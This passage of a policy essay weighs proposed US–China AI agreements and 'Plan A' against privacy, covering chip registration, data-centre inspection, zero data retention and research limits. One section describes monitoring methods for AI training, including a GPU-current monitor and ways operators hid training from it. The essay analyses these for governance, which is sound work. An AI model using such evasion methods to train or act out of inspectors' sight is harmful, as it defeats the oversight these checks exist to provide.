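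China might not want the deal either. The critical essay puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. A confident government might expect to catch up without letting foreign auditors into its data centres. But Alexander thinks an enforced tie would suit China because China is losing the race. Each side will sign only if it fears the race more than it values its chance of winning, and a single frightening accident or very successful model could change that.

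Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers rely so heavily on American progress that slowing it would slow them too. This approach would be much easier to start than a treaty, but it would work less well if Chinese companies no longer needed to learn from American models.

Governments have so far agreed to very little. In 2024 the United States and China agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

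These steps resemble the early stages of the path Scher and colleagues sketch. The two powers would begin with joint declarations and hotlines, then notify each other of large training runs, and agree on limits only after testing ways to check compliance.

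## Would the monitoring turn into general surveillance?

The MIRI agreement and Plan A would both send inspectors to data centres rather than homes. That protects people's privacy only if inspectors learn little about what people use the data centres for. After the AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026, critics called its chip rules Orwellian and a "global panopticon", a reference to a prison design that lets one guard watch every inmate. Scott Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules resemble those the United States already applies to addictive medicines such as Xanax.

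Plan A would require chip factories, companies that buy AI chips and the data centres that house them to register with the government and admit inspectors, as factories that make Xanax and pharmacies that sell it already must. Alexander expects this to be easier than regulating medicines, because there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them. He guesses that the AI chip industry would go from about average regulation to being among the most heavily regulated 5% of industries, and that chips would cost a few percent more. The price of computing falls by about 30% a year, so buyers would hardly notice the increase.

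The comparison with medicine is less reassuring once the drug reaches a patient. Pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors across the state can read, and the federal Drug Enforcement Administration spent years in court arguing that it could get these records in Oregon without a warrant. So a system with light rules for a few factories can still keep detailed records on millions of customers. For AI, the equivalent records are logs of what people asked a model.

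Alexander also points to chip rules that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026. By his account, chipmakers must check who their customers are, make sure those customers check their own customers, certify that the chips are physically secure, and send them to an independent laboratory for testing. He considers this a substantial part of what Plan A would require, and says none of the plan's critics seemed to mind. But the rules were conditions for selling certain chips to China. They don't apply to an American company filling a data centre in Ohio, whereas Plan A would cover that company and let a foreign government stop its chips. The January rules suggest that officials can follow a chip through several owners, but they aren't evidence that Americans already accept anything close to Plan A at home.

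### Reading the work itself

The comparison with medicines doesn't answer a privacy objection from the critic who complained that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. Plan A expects AI to do most of the world's work within a few years. Businesses would get their advice from AI, engineers would design products with it, and candidates would use it to plan campaigns. Nearly all of this would run in data centres with monitoring devices on their cables, so anyone who could read the traffic could read almost everything that mattered. The critic compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on everybody's computer.

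Plan A's main protection is zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no record of what users send or receive. Haslam (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* that zero-retention policies and servers cut off from the internet have become vital to some large customers. Nvidia can take its business elsewhere if it dislikes a provider's terms, but a person asking a chatbot about something private, such as a divorce, has no such bargaining power.

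Plan A would sort AI work by risk. Chatbots and most commercial, medical and legal work could run without records, though filters would still block dangerous requests. AI that built robots or chips, or did research relevant to engineered pandemics, would have to keep logs. Couriers under guard would take all of those logs, and some records of ordinary work, to the research sites for safety researchers to study. Only models behind the frontier could run with full zero data retention.

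The critic reports these worldwide caps from the plan:

| Privacy terms | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Full zero data retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| Probabilistic zero data retention, with some chance that a record survives | 100 million | 0.1% |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% |

The private share would feel larger to users than the percentages suggest, because much of the 100 billion would presumably run factories, robots and research. The middle cap is several times the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The smallest cap, 100,000 chips, would produce about 17 trillion tokens a day if each chip wrote 2,000 tokens a second, which is plausible for an efficient model. That is roughly 1,500 words a day for every person on Earth, enough for most people's private questions but not for an AI agent that ran a shop all day. The critic's objection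 is therefore stronger for people's work than for their private questions.

Whether the monitoring would turn into general surveillance also depends on how inspectors check the traffic. Under the system that Naci Cankaya and colleagues propose, governments would get only hashes of the messages and the operator would keep the messages themselves, whereas the critic assumes that governments could read the traffic as plain text. The weak point is the sealed facility that rechecks a sample, because real records have to go into it. Cankaya has estimated that physical isolation could limit covert leaks from such a facility to kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, stealing a model with a trillion weights would take about 250 years, but stealing a sentence of 100 characters would take less than a second. The isolation would therefore protect companies' models much better than their customers'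 secrets, although a spy could steal only from the records in the sample.

Some checks don't need records. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into a GPU while it was idle, answering requests or training a model. A monitor trained only on readings from permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing forbidden training, even when the training was disguised in any of five ways. When the operator hid training by alternating it with customers' requests, the monitor caught all 188 attempts, usually within about three seconds.

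The monitor also raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held for each of 100,000 chips, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rules on what inspectors could do after an alarm would then matter as much as the sensor. If every alarm entitled them to open the records, they would always have grounds to read messages, even though the monitor itself never reads them. The method can also miss cheating. Kimpson found that an operator who trained a model while the monitor was being calibrated to normal work could hide later training from it.

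*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a later paper by two of the people who wrote Plan A, makes a more modest proposal. Each company would log how many chip-hours every job used and what kind of work it was, then publish a summary. In the paper's example, slowing down means cutting research on more capable AI from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. The paper estimates that auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. The log would not need to contain anyone's conversations, but the sample entries include user accounts and the number of tokens processed. Such details can reveal a lot about people, which is why the NSA once collected similar ones about phone calls.

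A cruder agreement might be better for privacy. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) says that the checking tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Nobody could read users' messages in a data centre that was shut down, but the privacy problem arises because people will want the data centres running again.

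### A limit that failed and one that held

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress made it easier for the FBI to demand business records in terrorism investigations, and in 2006 it specified that the records had to be relevant to such an investigation. That year a court that meets in secret accepted the government's argument that practically all Americans' phone records were relevant, because some might prove useful. The NSA collected details of who called whom, when and for how long. The public learned of the court's decision only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013.

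In 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had not found a single case in which the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it that year. Courts and legislators corrected the abuse, but only after nine years, and they might not have acted without Edward Snowden's leak.

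Germany's motorway tolls are a more hopeful example. Since 2005 lorries have paid by distance, and cameras above the road photograph passing vehicles to catch drivers who don't pay. The law forbids using or seizing the data for any other purpose. Between 2008 and 2013 a lorry driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles, and the police hunting him could not use the toll records. They set up their own number-plate readers and caught him. Later in 2013 conservative politicians proposed giving the police access to the toll data, but dropped the idea after an outcry.

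The German limit was easier to defend partly because it was simpler and allowed no exceptions, whereas officials can stretch the word "relevant" in the American rule. A German prosecutor who used toll data would also have had to reveal it in open court, while Americans couldn't object to a decision they didn't know about. Plan A's categories are closer to the American rule, because somebody would have to decide which work counted as high risk. A rule modelled on the German one would ban every use of the records except checking compliance, and would bar them from all other court cases.

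### The same plan without its safeguards

Under Plan A, a power that breaks the limits on AI risks having its compute destroyed by the other power, but a government that stops respecting zero data retention faces no such penalty. The critic calls the privacy terms a hope rather than a plan and expects governments to drop them.

Another participant in the discussion argued more generally that for every plan that controls AI while sharing power, there is a nearly identical plan that keeps the controls and drops the sharing. The governments and companies carrying out the plan would gain by choosing the second version. The participant doubted, for example, that China would sign a Plan A with zero data retention instead of one without it. A very attentive public might insist on the safeguards, but the participant had little faith in voters who mostly choose the least bad candidate. On this view,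 only shutting down AI development avoids the problem.

Daniel Kokotajlo answered that there are degrees of concentration, and that a group of governments that includes some real democracies is much less bad than one global dictator. He agreed that advanced AI technologies "inherently concentrate power by default" and that this would be very hard to resist. But he said that governments could make any of the alternatives more authoritarian too, and that Plan A would at least spread frontier AI across more companies and countries and let the public see more of what they did. He added that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with much more zero data retention.

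Safeguards can last even when a near-identical plan could work without them. Any police force could operate without courts, but many are still subject to them. Whether a safeguard survives depends on who would lose if it were removed, and whether they could do anything about it. If the United States stopped publishing its AI research, China would lose something valuable and could threaten to leave the deal. But if the United States began reading Americans' conversations with chatbots, China would lose nothing, and might be doing the same to its own citizens. Plan A therefore protects openness about research much better than it protects privacy. A shutdown has the same weakness, because governments could close everyone else's data centres and secretly keep one of their own.

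One participant hoped that competition would protect users. European governments would want to use AI for state business without spying on one another, so they would audit the systems they shared. Companies that couldn't offer a more capable model than their rivals might offer a more private one. The critic doubted that governments would let foreigners use their secure systems and expected small companies to do more for privacy. Competition would probably protect governments and large firms, which can hire auditors, but it would help individuals only if they could buy the same service.

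The safeguards could lapse without anyone deciding to drop them. The AI Futures Project estimates a 50% chance that the deal will collapse or weaken significantly before 2040. If it collapsed, the foreign auditors would leave, but the monitoring devices would still be on the cables and each government would still control the sites in its territory.

### Open models, research and home computers

From 2030, Plan A would also have the United States and China ban big companies from training new open-weight models, because nobody can stop people from removing an open model's safeguards. Alexander concedes that this is a real loss of freedom, though he thinks companies may stop giving expensive models away anyway. Nobody would search computers for existing models, so enforcing the ban wouldn't require surveillance.

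It would, however, remove a way of escaping surveillance. A medium-sized company can run an open model on its own servers, and a specialist provider can offer one under strict privacy terms. Few individuals do this, but the critic thinks they benefit from the option, as they do from strong encryption. Widespread use of encryption protects those who need it, because encrypting messages would look suspicious if only criminals and dissidents did it. Anyone who begins to fear the government can also switch to it. The critic admits that open models probably wouldn't survive a period of very rapid AI progress even without Plan A, but sees no reason to give them up voluntarily.

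Plan A's duty to publish training methods would help competitors but not someone who wants to use AI privately at home. Alexander also worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban on open models without the duty to publish. One of the plan's authors accepted that allowing open models would probably lead to terrorists engineering pandemics eventually, but thought better defences might prevent the worst results. If the authors are willing to negotiate over the ban, it is the obvious part for civil liberties defenders to challenge first.

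Limits on research raise a different problem, because explaining a training method is speech. The MIRI agreement would ban teaching or publishing some methods. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to go further and make it illegal to found an AI laboratory, pay an AI researcher or train as one. The reader argued that most progress has come from people giving ideas away, as Google's researchers did when they published the transformer. That is a good reason to think a publication ban would slow AI down, but it also means the ban would have to cover a lot of ordinary scientific conversation.

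American law on nuclear secrets is a weaker precedent for restricting AI methods than it looks. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The author had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article for about six months, until a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case. AI has many more potential authors. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received over 21,000 papers in 2025. A government that seriously tried to stop methods from spreading would want to read researchers' private messages, which AI has made cheap to do.

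Plan A's authors compared three ways of handling research and made rough guesses about how much of the progress in methods would leak out.

| Approach | What researchers would have to accept | Share of progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly everything | A public log of what they do in research data centres | 67% |
| Publish approved reports | Working inside a guarded site | 47% |
| Keep methods secret | Staying on site, with no communication to the outside | 14% |

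The paper favours the first approach, which is also the least oppressive for researchers, because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than leaks. It estimates that even the harshest approach would leak one-seventh of the progress, so confining scientists would not eliminate the risk.

The third restriction is only a possibility. Plan A leaves phones and computers alone mainly because it estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all those in the world. Alexander argues that a criminal couldn't assemble that many devices, and a government couldn't do so secretly. But if production of consumer hardware looked likely to double, the plan would have governments either cap it and let manufacturers trade permits, or require chips that can't train AI. At present growth rates, that point would come in the mid-2030s, or sooner if training methods improved quickly. If methods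 became three times as efficient each year, the share of devices needed would fall from 5–10% to about 1% or less in two years, which is one reason Plan A wants to slow such improvements.

A tax or a redesigned chip would raise prices without letting anyone see what people do at home. The redesign might not work, though. In 2021 Nvidia released a gaming card that was supposed to run at half speed when mining Ethereum's currency. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published software that removed the limit, and by 2022 miners had broken the limits on later cards. If people could also remove the limits on their laptops, a government would have to accept the risk or start checking what people ran on them.

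### What governments can do already

Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist who once worked for the British government, criticised Plan A as central planning. He wrote that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research was permissible and cap the world's computing power and robots. He objected to the devices on data-centre cables and thought the plan fixed too much in advance, leaving little room for trial and error. He also expected it to turn a race between companies into a more dangerous one between states. Krier doesn't expect AI to transform the economy nearly as fast as Plan A does, so he sees less reason to accept such controls.

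The authors replied that Krier had misrepresented them. Their plan has no central planner and doesn't nationalise any company, and several of its limits would work through tradable permits. It would allow ten more years of trial and error before superintelligence. They also argued that the US president can already take over much of a company's work under the Defense Production Act, or block its models with export controls. The monitoring devices would let the public and other governments see what the US government could find out anyway.

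Some readers thought much of what the authors called misrepresentation was honest disagreement. The authors softened their reply and withdrew two complaints, including the one about the "cadre of elites". They are right that Plan A would leave companies in private hands and multiply the number of competitors. But Krier is right that a few officials would decide how capable AI could become, even if companies traded permits within that limit.

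The paper is also right that governments already have a lot of power over AI. Alexander says that the US government banned Claude Fable in 2026 until Anthropic promised more safeguards. But one reader pointed out that a president who uses such powers loses political support and can be defeated in court. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic partly failed in court. When a government has to ask a company for records, the company can refuse, tell its customers or sue. That protection would disappear if the government could read the traffic directly.

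### Is an unregulated race worse?

The case for accepting these risks depends on what would happen otherwise. *AI 2040* predicts that even if companies learn to control superintelligence, an unchecked race will leave a tiny group, or possibly one person, in command of the world's only superintelligent AI systems for some months. Scher and colleagues fear a similar outcome. Alexander describes a milder one, in which a single company dominates AI as Google came to dominate internet search, but also collects the money that now goes to the world's workers.

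Plan A expects that, under its proposal, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute in 2035. By Epoch AI's estimates, five companies already met that standard at the end of 2025, all of them American. The plan would therefore roughly double the number of serious competitors and spread them across more countries. The benefit would be much larger if the industry were otherwise to follow Epoch AI's projection, in which two companies end up with about 80% of the world's compute.

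*AI 2040* doesn't expect the winner of the race to be far ahead. A small lead would be decisive only if AI made research much faster. Suppose one company is three months ahead when AI makes its research ten times as fast. Its lead would then equal 30 months of progress at the old pace, about the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If a shortage of chips kept the speed-up to 50%, the lead would equal only four and a half months of progress, and rivals could probably keep up. The claim that a race concentrates power more than an agreement would therefore rests mostly on a prediction about how much AI will speed up research.

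The comparison between Plan A and a race also depends on whose power people fear. A race would give a few companies more power, but would leave room for open models and for companies that resist official demands. Plan A would weaken the leading companies and give the American and Chinese governments more control over everyone's AI. But governments are unlikely to stay out of a race once one company seems close to winning. Alexander expects the winning company's government to gradually merge with the company or seize it. The state would then have the same control as under Plan A, but without foreign auditors or any duty to publish.

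Chatbot users have no guarantee of privacy without an agreement either. Companies already read some conversations, and governments can demand the records. OpenAI, for example, banned a user's account for troubling messages months before that user killed eight people in a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026. Alexander cites reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, and that the company's leaders decided against it. Plan A promises chatbot users more privacy than they have now, but the loss of privacy would be much more serious if governments broke that promise.

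If AI is about to make research many times faster, an unregulated race is probably the greater danger to liberty, even if an agreement's privacy terms are weak. If it isn't, Plan A would create an enormous opportunity for surveillance in order to prevent a monopoly that competition might have prevented anyway. Alexander answers that governments won't adopt the plan until the danger is obvious, perhaps in 2028 or 2029, and that until then they need to take only small, reversible steps. But legislators rarely write careful limits when they are frightened. The Patriot Act, which later led to the collection of Americans' phone records, became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks. One of the small steps could be a strict rule on what inspectors may do with AI records, which legislators could write before there are any inspectors.
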